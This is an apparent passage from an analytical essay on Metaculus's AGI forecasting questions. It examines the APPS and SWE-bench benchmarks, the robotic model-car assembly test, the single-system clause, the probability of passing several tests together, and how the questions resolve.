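Scores rose slowly for smaller models and much faster for systems built on GPT-4. On a sample of 180 interview problems, *Magicoder* (2023) reports a best score of 11.7% for a model small enough to run on a single computer. The survey *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) lists 5.6% for a small version of DeepMind's AlphaCode and 55.0% for CodeChain, a method that used GPT-4.

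The highest interview-level score appears to be the 77.5% that Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI-for-Science Low-code Platform with Bayesian Adversarial Multi-Agent Framework*, reported in March 2026. Their system runs GPT-4o in several roles:

1. One agent plans the task and writes its own test cases.
2. Another writes several candidate programs.
3. A third scores the candidates, giving more weight to tests that good programs pass and bad ones fail.
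4. The most useful tests and programs go into the next prompt, for up to three rounds by default, and the system submits the best candidate.

| System | Year | Interview problems solved | Problems used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 2021 | 0.03% | All 3,000 |
| GPT-2 with extra training | 2021 | 0.70% | All 3,000 |
| AlphaCode, small version | 2022 | 5.6% | – |
| Magicoder | 2023 | 11.7% | Sample of 180 |
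| CodeChain with GPT-4 | 2023 | 55.0% | – |
| GPT-4o alone | 2026 | 43.5% | Probably a small sample |
| GPT-4o in Zeng and colleagues' system | 2026 | 77.5% | – |
| Strong question | | 90% | |

These figures aren't strictly comparable. CodeChain's results at the three levels would average 51.9% over the full test set, but the survey gives its overall score as 61.5%, so the numbers can't all come from that set. Zeng and colleagues report 43.5% for GPT-4o alone and 52.2% and 65.2% for two earlier methods. Those scores match 20, 24 and 30 correct answers out of 46, which suggests a small sample. Their own 77.5% doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 46, so they may have used different problems or averaged several runs. With about 46 problems, the standard error would be roughly 6 points, so the true figure could be well above or below 77.5%, though 90% would still be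 about two standard errors away.

It is also debatable whether a system that drafts several programs and picks one satisfies the rule against choosing the best of several. The rule is presumably meant mainly to stop anyone from using the hidden test cases to choose. A system that tests its drafts on cases it wrote itself works as a careful programmer would, so it should probably count if it submits only one program.

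### Faults in the APPS test cases

Some APPS problems have only two or three test cases, which a wrong program can pass by luck, particularly when the only possible answers are "YES" and "NO". Hendrycks and colleagues checked by hand and found that 8 of the 12 GPT-Neo programs that passed problems with two test cases were wrong, as was 1 of the 6 that passed problems with three.

Hendrycks and colleagues got a false positive rate of under 1% by dividing the 8 wrong programs by all the two-case problems that GPT-Neo hadn't properly solved, about 890. That rate is a reasonable measure of how much luck had added to GPT-Neo's score, but a poor guide for stronger models. Most of GPT-Neo's programs were so wrong that they would have failed any test, whereas a strong model's mistakes tend to be subtle, and two test cases will often miss them. By Hendrycks and colleagues' counts, about a third of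 the 5,000 test problems have three cases or fewer. DeepMind's *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) also describes the false positive rate in APPS as high.

Other faults lower scores. Hendrycks and colleagues assumed that no correct program would fail, since thousands of people had used the test cases on the original websites. But *Enhancing Code LLMs with Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2024) describes APPS+, a cleaned version that leaves out defective entries and standardises input and output formats. It has 7,456 entries, compared with 10,000 in the original.

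The smaller number doesn't mean that a quarter of the original problems are impossible. But a pass allows only 300 failures at the interview level. If more than 300 of those problems reject every correct program, no programmer could honestly reach 90%, much as no virologist could honestly have reached 75% on MMLU. Weak test cases raise scores, so it is hard to tell whether APPS is harder or easier than intended.

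### Why few laboratories report APPS

Ånestrand complained in February 2025 that most of the best models had no published score on either exam, and had to guess that OpenAI's o3 would get more than 50% on APPS. The shortage of APPS scores is odd, because coding is one of the abilities AI companies advertise most. The record APPS score comes from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, with extensive scaffolding.

Much stronger models now exist. The *IQuest-Coder-V1 Technical Report* (2026) lists scores of 87.1% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 87.0% for GPT-5.1 on a recent version of LiveCodeBench, which uses newer contest problems. Leading models have improved further since. They can very probably write programs at the "interview" level of APPS, but whether Metaculus could accept that in place of a score is a separate question.

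*A Survey on Code Generation with LLM-based Agents* (2025) still names APPS as one of the three most representative benchmarks for contest-level programming, but a company launching a model has little reason to run it. The problems and many solutions have been on the web for years, so a high score could partly reflect memorization, and newer tests distinguish leading models more clearly. Many of those tests also involve changing a large existing program, which is closer to what customers pay for.

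SWE-bench Verified, one of the tests that took over this role, ran into the same problems within two years. It consists of 500 real bugs and feature requests from 12 open-source Python projects, and a model solves a problem if its change to the code passes the project's tests. OpenAI had at least three engineers review each problem before it released the set in August 2024. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it and urged other developers to do the same, as the company's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains.

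OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some tests required details that the problem never mentioned. In one case, a correct fix would fail unless the model happened to name a new function "get_annotation". Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

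The 59.4% applies only to the audited problems, so it represents about 82 problems, or 16.4% of the benchmark's 500. If nobody could solve those 82 without inside knowledge, the highest possible score without it would be 83.6%, and the best score at the time was already 80.9%. A forecasting question that required 90% on SWE-bench Verified would have had much the same defect as the strong question's old floor in virology.

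Models could exceed such a ceiling by memorizing the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning for one of them included information about a later release of the software. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a problem's description and official solution when given only its identification number. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* also lists the benchmark as "Flawed".

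OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-bench Pro, and later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's problems are broken. By then, the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the broken problems have tests that are too lenient, so not all of them lower the score.

Metaculus can't easily drop APPS from a question that is already open, whereas a company can abandon a benchmark as soon as an audit finds it faulty. Running a leading model on all 3,000 interview problems and having programmers check the failures would be fairly cheap, and would show whether the model passes and whether the faulty problems make a score of 90% unattainable.

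## The robot assembly test: a model car built from instructions

The assembly test in the strong question is the only test in either bundle that requires a body. A system has to build a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4, a Formula One car from 1979, by following instructions written for people.

### What the kit involves

The kit's design predates the "circa-2021" date given in the criterion. *Ferrari 312 T4 F1 1979*, an entry in the Scalemates database of model kits, dates it to 2014, when De Agostini sold it in instalments. Agora Models sells a later edition. According to the company's *1979 Ferrari 312 T4*, this edition has about 450 parts in die-cast metal and plastic, and the finished car is 55 cm long and weighs 2.65 kg.

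The instructions, Agora Models' *The Legendary 1970s F1 Ferrari*, cover 112 stages in 12 packs. Agora gives no build time. If a stage took a person 15 minutes on average, the whole car would take 28 hours, not counting drying time for glue and paint.

Each stage combines photographs with short written steps. In the first stage of the older guide, Centauria's *Build the Ferrari* (2014), the builder soaks a thin decal in warm water for about 30 seconds, slides it onto the front spoiler with tweezers and nudges it into place with a cotton bud. After the decals have dried for several hours, the builder sands the chrome off the sides of the spoiler, because glue won't stick to chrome, and attaches two brackets.

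Many later steps involve very small screws. Agora Models lists 16 types, the smallest 1.7 mm wide and 3 mm long, and the last pack uses at least three more. Types J and N have the same size, head shape and colour but different threads, because J cuts its own groove in plastic while N fits a threaded metal hole. But the instructions for each stage specify the type needed, and the stage usually comes with its own screws, so a builder who keeps the stages separate will seldom have to tell the two apart.

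The builder also has to judge how hard to push. If one of the engine's intake trumpets doesn't fit, the builder should widen the hole with a file, since forcing it in could cause damage. Two stages later, joining the two halves of the engine does require force. The builder then has to run 12 flexible spark plug leads past the trumpets and under a flange, and fit each one onto its pin.

In a build this long, even a low error rate is a serious problem. Suppose a robot fits each of the 450 parts correctly 99% of the time and never notices a mistake. Its chance of building a flawless car is

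0.99^450 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1%. If it notices and repairs nine mistakes out of ten, it gets 99.9% of the parts right in the end, and its chance rises to

0.999^450 ≈ 0.64.

Recovering from mistakes matters at least as much as a steady grip. Most stages of the instructions end with a photograph of the correct result, which the builder can compare with the model car to catch mistakes. But some mistakes are hard to undo, such as gluing a part in the wrong place or cutting a lead too short.

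### How much the criterion leaves open

Allowing an equivalent model is useful because the original may be hard to get. Agora advertises a special edition of 60 sets, for club members only.

What counts as equivalent is less clear. A different car or aircraft kit with hundreds of parts, several kinds of fastener and some flexible pieces probably qualifies, while a flat-pack stool with a handful of parts surely doesn't. The criterion also requires "general robotic capabilities" and human-readable instructions, which should rule out a machine programmed to build one particular kit.

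The text sets no time limit and no maximum number of attempts. A robot that took three weeks and ruined nine kits before finishing the tenth could therefore meet the criterion, though it would be useless in a factory. The text also doesn't define "satisfactorily". The last ten stages mostly add an alternative rear wing, rain tyres and display stands, and failing a robot for leaving those out would be harsh.

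### Turning a manual into a plan

A robot has to work out which parts go together, and in what order, before it moves anything. Researchers have mostly studied this with IKEA furniture, whose manuals are largely drawings.

*Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on 102 items. Working only from the shapes of the parts, the model produced an entirely correct plan for four items (3.9%). With the full manual, it did so for nine (8.8%). Most plans had the main connections right but contained errors in the details. The model had trouble matching flat drawings to solid parts and tracking those parts from one page to the next.

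Choosing the exact part is also difficult. A model may work out that a step needs four screws but not which four. *CAPER* (Xi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a small model that processes text and images, and added software that restricted its choices to parts listed in the manual. *CAPER* tested the system on 15 pieces of furniture that weren't in the model's training data. The system produced a plan for only ten of them, and scored about 56% on a measure that penalises both wrong and missing parts. Its first drafts also used 51 more parts than the boxes contained. A final check deleted the surplus but didn't replace it with the right parts, so the score hardly changed.

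Planning the Ferrari's assembly should be easier than these results suggest, because its instructions use words as well as pictures, specify the screw for each step, and divide the job into 112 short stages. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and Xi and colleagues chose a small model, so a leading system of late 2026 would probably read the manual much better, but this is a guess because neither experiment tested one.

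### Robots that assemble furniture

Tie, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Manual2Skill*, went from the manual to real furniture. Their system works in three steps:

1. GPT-4o looks at the manual and a photograph of the parts, and works out which parts to join at each step.
2. A second model, which the researchers trained on computer-generated chairs, tables and lamps, estimates where each part should end up.
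3. A planning program finds a path that avoids collisions, and two robot arms move the parts along it.

The system was tested ten times on each of four IKEA products (a stool, a shelf, a chair and a box). On average, it completed from 60% of the steps for the stool to 85% for the box. These figures don't measure how often it finished a whole product.

People did some of the hardest work. They cropped the manual's pages by hand to keep drawings of nails and human figures from distracting GPT-4o. After a robot arm brought a part close to its place, a person pushed it in. The system did not drive screws. Even when the researchers supplied the exact target positions, it completed only 72.5% to 90% of the steps, and failures came mainly from blocked paths and poor grips.

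In simulation, the system assembled 29 of 50 items, each with six parts or fewer. The test moved the parts without simulating the arms, so it mainly measured the plan and the positions. *Manual2Skill++* (2025), a later version, extracts each connector's type, specification and location from the manual, information the first version ignored. Its full process, from reading to assembly, ran only in simulation, on four tasks that included toys and manufactured components.

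### Language models at the controls

Tie and colleagues used a language model to plan and other software to control the movement. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), published by the AI company Anthropic in July, describes tests in which language models controlled the movement too. Models from several companies operated a simulated arm in a kitchen. A typical task was to put a plate on the stove. After each movement, the model received new images and readings from the gripper's force sensors, then chose the next movement.

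The models finished between 0% and 5.5% of the tasks, and Claude Mythos Preview did best. The simulation paused while the models decided what to do. This is less of an advantage here than in a video game, because a plate on a counter stays where it is. Car parts on a workbench also stay in place, so slow thinking shouldn't prevent a model from building the Ferrari.

Locating objects seems to have been a larger problem. Berman and colleagues gave the models a cursor they could place on the gripper camera's image to identify what was there and find its distance. With the cursor, Mythos Preview's success rate on ten of the tasks rose from 6% to 32%. Depth maps and coloured outlines of objects made little difference.

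They also paired each language model with MolmoAct, a neural network trained to turn camera images and an instruction into arm movements. The language model could accept, change or replace each movement that MolmoAct proposed. This worked far better than direct control, but every pairing did worse than MolmoAct alone, because the language models overruled it when they should not have. On three new tasks that MolmoAct could not do, however, Mythos Preview completed a significant share.

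| Test | Task | Result | Human help | Training for the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tie and colleagues, real arms | Four IKEA products, ten trials each | 60–85% of steps | People cropped the manual and did the insertions | One module, on simulated furniture |
| Tie and colleagues, simulation | 50 products of up to six parts | 29 assembled | People cropped the manual | One module, on simulated furniture |
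| Berman and colleagues, direct control | Single kitchen tasks | 0–5.5% of tasks | None, but the simulation paused | None specific to robots |
| Berman and colleagues, with MolmoAct | The same kitchen tasks | Much higher, but below MolmoAct alone | None | MolmoAct was familiar with the tasks |

None of the kitchen tasks involved assembly or screws, and each was tiny compared with one stage of the Ferrari. The models may also struggle with a long build. When Berman and colleagues deleted most of the record of a task's earlier steps, only one model did significantly worse. The others seem to have relied mainly on the last few steps. Someone building the Ferrari has to retrieve pieces set aside many stages earlier, and at stage 106 has to remove the rear shock absorbers and later refit them. A model could keep written notes, but it would have to select the right details to record.

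### What these systems have not combined

Each of these projects covers part of the criterion. Language models can read some manuals, arms can carry large parts to roughly the right place, and a trained network can carry out short instructions. But the one project here that assembled real furniture relied on people for the insertions, which a kit full of press fits and 3 mm screws requires. It also involved none of the long sequences, flexible wires or repairs that make the Ferrari difficult. Robots would therefore need new abilities as well as greater reliability to go from assembling a stool to assembling the Ferrari.

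A robot that finished the car could still fail the unity clause, because most current robots combine several programs in some way and a strict reading could disqualify them. A language model that directs a general-purpose movement network seems to fit the spirit of the clause, since the network would work on many jobs. A module trained only to position pieces of furniture is closer to the specialised programs that the clause excludes.

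### Whether AGI needs to handle objects

Common definitions of AGI don't settle whether a system must be able to assemble a model car. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter edited by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, quotes OpenAI's definition, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work," and Wikipedia's, which requires a system to match people "across virtually all cognitive tasks". The newsletter treats the two as similar, but they can differ on physical tasks. Physical skill counts under OpenAI's definition because electricians and cooks do economically valuable work, but the word "most" would let a system skip it if desk work made up more than half the total. Under Wikipedia's definition, the answer depends on whether building a model car is a cognitive task.

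Much of the work of assembling a model car is reasoning. The builder has to work out from a photograph which way round a part goes, decide whether to force a tight part or file it down, and notice when something looks wrong. The cursor result supports this, because the simulated arm was the same in both conditions and the models did much better once they knew where objects were. They failed partly because they didn't understand the scene, which is a gap in a system that is supposed to be general.

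The MolmoAct results suggest the opposite, because a network that could hardly have discussed the kitchen tasks did them better than language models that could explain them. If skill with a robot arm comes mostly from practice at moving, testing that skill is a poor way to measure reasoning. We don't think a person who loses the use of their hands has become less intelligent. The criterion lets developers supply the hardware, which partly answers this objection, but the system still has to learn to use it.

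Another objection to the assembly test is practical. A system that could do all desk work would transform the economy even if it couldn't build the model car, but the strong question would stay open until a system passed every test. The weak question wouldn't mark the change either, because its four tests are short and much easier than most office jobs.

Including the model car is reasonable, since a definition meant to cover manual as well as mental work needs some test of this kind. But people often quote the strong question's date in discussions about office jobs, and the assembly test could make that date years too late for this purpose.

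## One system, all tests: what the conjunction does to the date

By late 2026, AI systems had passed or nearly passed several of the eight tests, but they were mostly different systems. Ethan Mollick's tally of three passes on the weak question, for example, relied on three different models, according to Blockchain News. The unity clause does not allow results from different systems to be combined.

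### What the clause requires

On Metaculus, a system counts as unified if it can, for example, explain how it reasoned about an SAT problem or a pronoun puzzle, or describe its progress and name the objects on the screen while it plays the Atari game. According to a note in brackets, this requirement is meant to exclude a collection of sub-systems that each specialise in one task, and to require "a single system applicable to many problems", more than to test introspection.

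A system could satisfy every example and still be what the clause is meant to exclude. For instance, a developer could put four specialised programs behind one chat window and add a language model to describe what each was doing. The explanations might not even need to be accurate, since the clause isn't meant to require introspection. Administrators would presumably go by the clause's aim rather than its examples.

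Some readers think the clause is stricter than it is. In Manifold's *In what year will we have AGI*, a paraphrase of the strong question requires the system to "fully explain itself", which most people couldn't do either.

### Tools, programs and robot controllers

Metaculus asks for a single software system, which is broader than a single neural network. A language model that works through tools should therefore qualify if the tools don't do the reasoning. Tom's Hardware reports that Astra made 3,336 tool calls when it played *Portal*. The tools relayed information and inputs, but the model decided what to do.

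A model that writes a program to play the game for it is harder to classify. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes a method in which the model examines images of a game, writes a program and tests the code before submitting it. During the run, the program stays fixed and chooses an action every 200 milliseconds from the latest screenshots, without calling the model each time. Afterwards, the model inspects a record of the run and can revise the program. This would avoid the pauses that made Joey Krug doubt whether Astra's *Montezuma's Revenge* run met the criteria.

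The approach seems to work well. *Code to Control* (2026) tested a similar method on six Atari games, and in every game the method outscored a language model that chose each action itself. It also beat PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, after PPO had trained for 100,000 steps.

One argument for treating the model and its program as a single system is that the model could write a different program for a different game, so the general ability lies in the model. But a person who writes a chess program doesn't become a better chess player by doing so.

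The clause's example also poses a problem, because in it the system identifies objects during play. In *AutoHarness* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote complete programs for 16 one-player text games, with an average of about 89 rounds of revision. No language model ran while those programs played, so playing cost almost nothing, compared with about $640 for the experiments with GPT-5.2. But the programs alone couldn't have discussed the game. A developer could fix this by having the model watch the screen and comment while its program plays, though a sceptic might then object that the model is only commenting on the game, not playing it.

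It also matters who builds the specialised parts. In January 2026, Kenny believed that a language model would win *NetHack* only if someone carefully handcrafted the software around it. By September, Astra had won with software it wrote itself, and Kenny had neither written nor read any of the code. Because Astra could build those parts itself, the case for calling the result one system is much stronger.

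The decision model Jev, which finished *Pokémon Red* that same month, is a clear contrast, because people and another model had adapted the whole setup to a single game. Jev picks from a list of options and can't read the screen or produce text. Tom's Hardware's *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* reports that Claude Opus 5 followed the game log and rewrote the options when Jev got stuck, and that useful tips from viewers were added to the list. The changelog for the surrounding software had 474 entries.

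A similar problem arises when a language model plans and a separate network acts. In *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a planner chose the goals in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and a network trained on that room carried them out. That network is a specialised sub-system, as a robot controller trained only to build the Ferrari would be.

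Even general-purpose software around a model can change its results considerably. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, ARC Prize scored Astra at 62.7% when the model could carry forward notes it chose to keep. Astra scored 99.9% with software that preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. A tester could avoid most disputes by choosing the model and software before the first test and keeping both unchanged for all four, though the clause doesn't require this.

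### One network trained for the tests

A developer could also avoid sub-systems by training one language model further on pronoun puzzles, SAT problems, *Montezuma's Revenge* and human conversations. The same network would do all four tasks and could still discuss its answers, so it would be hard to call it cobbled together. But it might not improve at anything else, and might even get worse, since training on narrow tasks can damage a model's other skills.

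People have suggested for years that this might work. After GPT-4 came out, the software designer Andy Matuschak wrote in his notes that he was "pretty confident" a fine-tuned version could already pass the weak question's first three tests. He was less sure about the Atari game, because GPT-4 was too slow to play in real time. A commenter on Manifold suspected that fine-tuning existing models would be enough to pass the strong question's tests, but that seems optimistic because they include the model car task.

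The phrase "applicable to many problems" gives administrators some grounds to reject a system trained in this way. However, a fine-tuned language model could probably still write letters and summarise documents, so its developer could reasonably say that it met this condition. A better objection is that its scores would mostly reflect training for the tests, but the clause doesn't forbid such training, and only the Atari game still has a limit on practice.

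Training one network on many tasks is less open to this objection. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* guesses that a larger version of Gato, a single network that DeepMind trained on hundreds of tasks, could probably get through *Montezuma's Revenge* without special training.

A more recent example is Lumine 2, an open language model trained on more than 10,000 hours of play across 134 games. *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the agent finished the game's main story using only the screen, a keyboard and a mouse. Its training averaged about 75 hours per game, which is within the weak question's 100-hour limit. Lumine 2 would satisfy most readings of the unity clause, but someone would have to test whether it can still do school mathematics after so much training on games.

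A forecasting question can explicitly exclude special training. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) scored a forecast that AI would match an ordinary ten-year-old at *Pokémon* or a game about as hard. The forecast ruled out fine-tuning for the purpose and allowed only a general-purpose scaffold, meaning the software around a model. That wording guards against narrow preparation better than the unity clause does, but it is harder to check because outsiders rarely know what a company trained its model on.

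The strong question has the same gap. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* raises the possibility that a rigid model that can't create truly new capabilities for itself could still satisfy the question's criteria. The market gave a 76% chance that the question is too weak, but traders had staked so little play money that the figure is very weak evidence.

### The chance of passing every test

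Requiring every test makes the date later, even without the unity clause, because the bundle isn't complete until the last test is passed.

Suppose a forecaster gives *n* tests separate chances p₁, …, pₙ of being passed by year *t*. The chance that all of them have been passed can't exceed the smallest of those chances, because passing everything includes passing the least likely test. For a lower limit, consider the failures. The chance of at least one failure is no more than the separate chances of failure added together, (1 − p₁) + … + (1 − pₙ). Subtracting that sum from 1 gives

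max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ P(all passed by *t*) ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

If a system has an 80% chance of passing each of four tests, its chance of passing all four is between 20% and 80%. It is 20% if the system never fails more than one test, because the four 20% chances of failure then add up to 80%. It is 80% if the system always passes or fails all four together, and about 41% (0.8^4) if the results are independent.

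A question could instead require any three of the four, as some bets on AI do in one form or another. If the tests are independent, the chance is

0.8^4 + 4 × 0.8^3 × 0.2 ≈ 0.82.

| How the tests are related | All four | At least three of four |
|---|---|---|
| No two fail together | 20% | 100% |
| Independent | 41% | 82% |
| All pass or fail together | 80% | 80% |

Progress on the four tests is probably somewhere between independent and fully dependent. A better general model tends to improve at puzzles, exams and conversation together, which raises the chance of passing all four tests to more than 41%. But the robot test also depends on progress in hardware. Results on the conversation test could even get worse as models become more useful, if developers also train them not to pass as human.

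The tests aren't equally difficult, either. Suppose three have a 97% chance of being passed by some date and the fourth has a 50% chance. The chance of passing all four is between 41% and 50% however the tests are related, so the forecast depends mostly on the fourth test. Requiring only three of the four would raise the chance to about 95% if the tests are independent, because a developer could skip the hard one. For a question like the weak one, where two or three tests are close to settled, relaxing the threshold would remove most of what is left to forecast.

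Readers can use the same rule to check a published date. On 26 October 2026, Metaculus showed a median of 8 November 2030 for the strong question. Anyone who accepts that date should give at least even odds that by then a robot will have built the model Ferrari, or that Metaculus will have accepted something in its place. If the four tests were independent and equally likely to be passed by then, each would need a probability of 0.5^(1/4), or about 84%.

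### How long the wait for all four can be

Suppose instead that a forecaster thinks of each test as a waiting time with a median of 5 years. The simplest model is the exponential distribution, in which the chance of a pass in the next month stays the same however long people have already waited. The chance that one test has been passed by year *t* is 1 − 2^(−*t*/5). For four independent tests, the median wait for all of them is the solution of

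(1 − 2^(−*t*/5))^4 = 1/2,

which is *t* ≈ 13.3 years. After 5 years, the chance that all four have been passed is only 1 in 16. If the four waiting times are fully dependent, so that one breakthrough settles every test, the median stays at 5 years.

A forecaster could therefore say "about five years" for every component and "about thirteen" for the bundle without contradicting herself. The gap is so large partly because exponential waiting times vary widely. If each date followed a bell curve centred on year 5, the median for all four would be about 6 years with a standard deviation of one year, and about 8 with a standard deviation of three. Requiring every test therefore delays the date most when forecasters are least certain about the component dates.

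### Waiting for one system to pass everything

The calculations so far allow different systems to pass different tests. The unity clause can only push the date later. Suppose system A passes the SAT test in 2023 and the Atari game in 2027, while system B passes the game in 2024 and the SAT test in 2025. Systems have passed both tests by 2024, but no single system has done so until 2025. In general, if T(*i*, *s*) is the date on which system *s* passes test *i*,

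max over tests (min over systems T) ≤ min over systems (max over tests T).

The left side is the date you get by ticking off each test when any system first passes it, and the right side is the date needed to resolve the question.

The gap was enormous for earlier specialist systems. RND explored all 24 rooms of *Montezuma's Revenge* but couldn't read a sentence, and Unicorn, which scored over 90% on the WinoGrande pronoun puzzles, couldn't play a video game. The gap should be smaller for general models, since a new version usually keeps the abilities of the old one. But OpenAI has discontinued GPT-4.5, the model with the best-known Turing test result, so outside researchers can't give it the other three tests.

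Somebody also has to run the tests. Suppose that developers replace the leading model every six months, and that each of the weak question's four tests has an independent, even chance of being run properly on a model before it is replaced. On average, one model in 16 would then take all four tests, and the average wait would be eight years even if every model could pass. That estimate is too pessimistic, because anyone who wanted to settle the question would run all four tests on the same model, but developers have little reason to do so. OpenAI's launch page for GPT-6 Astra opens with results on FrontierMath Tier 4, ARC-AGI-3 and ExploitBench, none of which is in either bundle.

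It is unclear whether such a delay would change the official date, which is the day the qualifying system "and its capabilities" first became public. On a broad reading, a launch announcement is enough, so if someone showed in 2029 that Astra could pass all four tests, the weak question could still resolve to September 2026. On a narrow reading, the capabilities are those the four tests measure, so the date would be when the results came out. A forecaster who thinks Astra can already pass might therefore choose 2026 on the broad reading and a date several years later on the narrow one.

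### Where each test stands

No single system is known to have passed all four tests of either question. Astra is a natural candidate to pass the weak question's four, but its only prominent result on any of them is the one in Krug's video.

| Question | Component | Best candidate with a published result | Result | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Turing test | GPT-5 | Passed as human 59% of the time in 15-minute conversations | Reasonably well-informed judges |
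| Weak | Winograd schemas | Unicorn | 91.3% on WinoGrande | A pass by a general model (GPT-4 scored 87.5%) |
| Weak | SAT mathematics | GPT-4 | 700 points, with 600 needed | A run from page images alone |
| Weak | *Montezuma's Revenge* | GPT-6 Astra | Reached the third level | A count of the rooms, and proof that it used only the screen and controls and stayed within 100 hours of practice |
| **Weak** | **All four** | **None** | | **One system that passes every test** |
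| Strong | Adversarial Turing test | GPT-5 | Passed as human 59% of the time in 15-minute text conversations | Two hours, with images and audio |
| Strong | Robotic assembly | Tie and colleagues' robot arms | 60–85% of the steps for four IKEA products | Insertions without human help, screws, and a kit with hundreds of parts |
| Strong | MMLU | Claude 3.5 Sonnet and later models | 90.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nothing |
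| Strong | APPS | GPT-4o in Zeng and colleagues' system | 77.5% | A score of 90%, perhaps from a newer model |
| **Strong** | **All four** | **None** | | **One system that passes every test** |

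## Who decides when the required test was never run

Nobody has put a single system through all four tests of either bundle, but Metaculus could resolve both questions without that happening. The original text of the weak question, as Metaculus published it, offers three routes:

1. Someone demonstrates a system that meets the criteria.
2. The developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system is able to meet them.
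3. If people dispute whether a system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts, whom he chooses "in good faith", decide by majority vote.

The copy from Our World in Data (2023) has the same three routes. The known edits since then changed the tests but not the routes, so all three very probably still apply. The strong question also has them, except that its panel can vote even if nobody disputes the result.

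Only a demonstration requires anyone to run a test. Developers only have to make a credible claim about what their system could do, and the panel can rely on any evidence its members find convincing. The question's author has a strong position on the panel because he picks the two experts and needs only one of them to agree with him. If the experts voted independently and were each equally likely to vote either way, he would win 1 − 0.5² = 75% of the time. The original text has no rule for replacing him, although the question can stay open until 2200.

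Metaculus still listed both questions as open on 26 October 2026. As of 4 December, there was no sign that anyone had ruled on either question or convened a panel. People were still commenting on Anthony's weak question, which had 565 comments in late October 2025 and 682 a year later.

Forecasters were arguing about untested systems when GPT-4 was new. In the forum discussion *Is weakly general AI already possible*, one participant reasoned that if OpenAI could already build a qualifying system, most of the remaining uncertainty was about when the company would find it worthwhile. Another objection was that the Loebner standard was still out of reach, because a judge could ask the program to play a board game over text and GPT-4 was bad at most of them. A properly run conversation test would have largely settled this.

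### When another test can stand in

The strong question accepts a "sufficiently similar" demonstration in place of the two-hour conversation or the model car, but somebody still has to run a test. An expert's opinion that a robot could build the car, for example, would affect the resolution only through the panel.

The criteria for the knowledge and programming exams don't allow a "sufficiently similar" result to count. Even if Metaculus's administrators were convinced that a model writes better programs than APPS requires, they couldn't accept its score on a newer programming exam instead. They would need an APPS score, a developer's statement or a vote. This matters little in practice because anyone can download APPS and run it. The weak question allows substitutes for its pronoun and conversation tests, but not for its exam or its video game.

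For the conversation test, the administrators also have to decide whether the test was well designed. Manifold's *AGI When?* market leaves a similar decision to a committee, and traders there have discussed how much evidence it should want. One wondered what percentage would count as passing "reliably" and thought the committee might ask for more data than "2 out of 3 judges".

That would be a sensible request. Suppose a machine is so convincing that each of three judges can only guess. It fools at least two of them half the time. A much weaker machine that fools each judge 30% of the time manages it in

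3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ ≈ 22%

of tests. Two judges out of three is therefore only about 2.3 times as likely from the perfect impostor as from the weak one. The strong question accepts a single demonstration, so an administrator who wanted better evidence would have to insist on a larger panel of judges as part of good design.

### How the answer can be earlier than the decision

The weak question resolves to the date the system was first publicly described, so a delay in the administrator's ruling can't change the answer.

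A betting contract on when a US government shutdown would end shows what can go wrong without such a rule. The contract relied on the website of the Office of Personnel Management, according to *What to do when prediction markets fail*, a newsletter article from the investment firm a16z crypto. President Trump signed the funding bill on 12 November, but the office didn't update its site until the next day, so traders who had correctly picked the 12th lost their bets.

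Backdating a resolution could leave later forecasts unscored. The early page for the weak question includes a notice telling users whose predictions all "came after the resolution" that they neither gained nor lost points. If Metaculus applied the same principle to a backdated answer, and ruled in 2028 that Astra had qualified when it launched on 3 September 2026, forecasts from October 2026 would earn no points, however accurate they were.

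Under that rule, a forecaster who cared only about her score should put no probability on dates that have already passed. If the answer is one of those dates, her new forecast doesn't count, and if it isn't, she has wasted that probability. Yet in late October 2026 at least a quarter of the community's probability was on past dates, so some forecasters may be ignoring this incentive or may not have updated their forecasts. Metaculus may also handle backdated answers differently now, in which case forecasting a past date could still improve her score.

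### Whether "AGI has arrived" counts as a developer's statement

On the day Astra launched, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that he thought the company had reached AGI ("I think we're there") but left readers to decide for themselves (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). According to Constantin, OpenAI defines AGI as systems that are generally smarter than humans.

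Brockman was vaguer elsewhere in the briefing. According to an account in The New Stack, which Siegler (2026) quotes in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it had achieved AGI, he replied that the term no longer had contractual consequences, as it once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, and described it as a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

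A few days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, congratulated OpenAI and wrote that AGI had arrived. Revell (2026) reports in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* that OpenAI had trained Astra on more than 100,000 Nvidia chips and that 400,000 more were on the way. Brockman shared Huang's post and added that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

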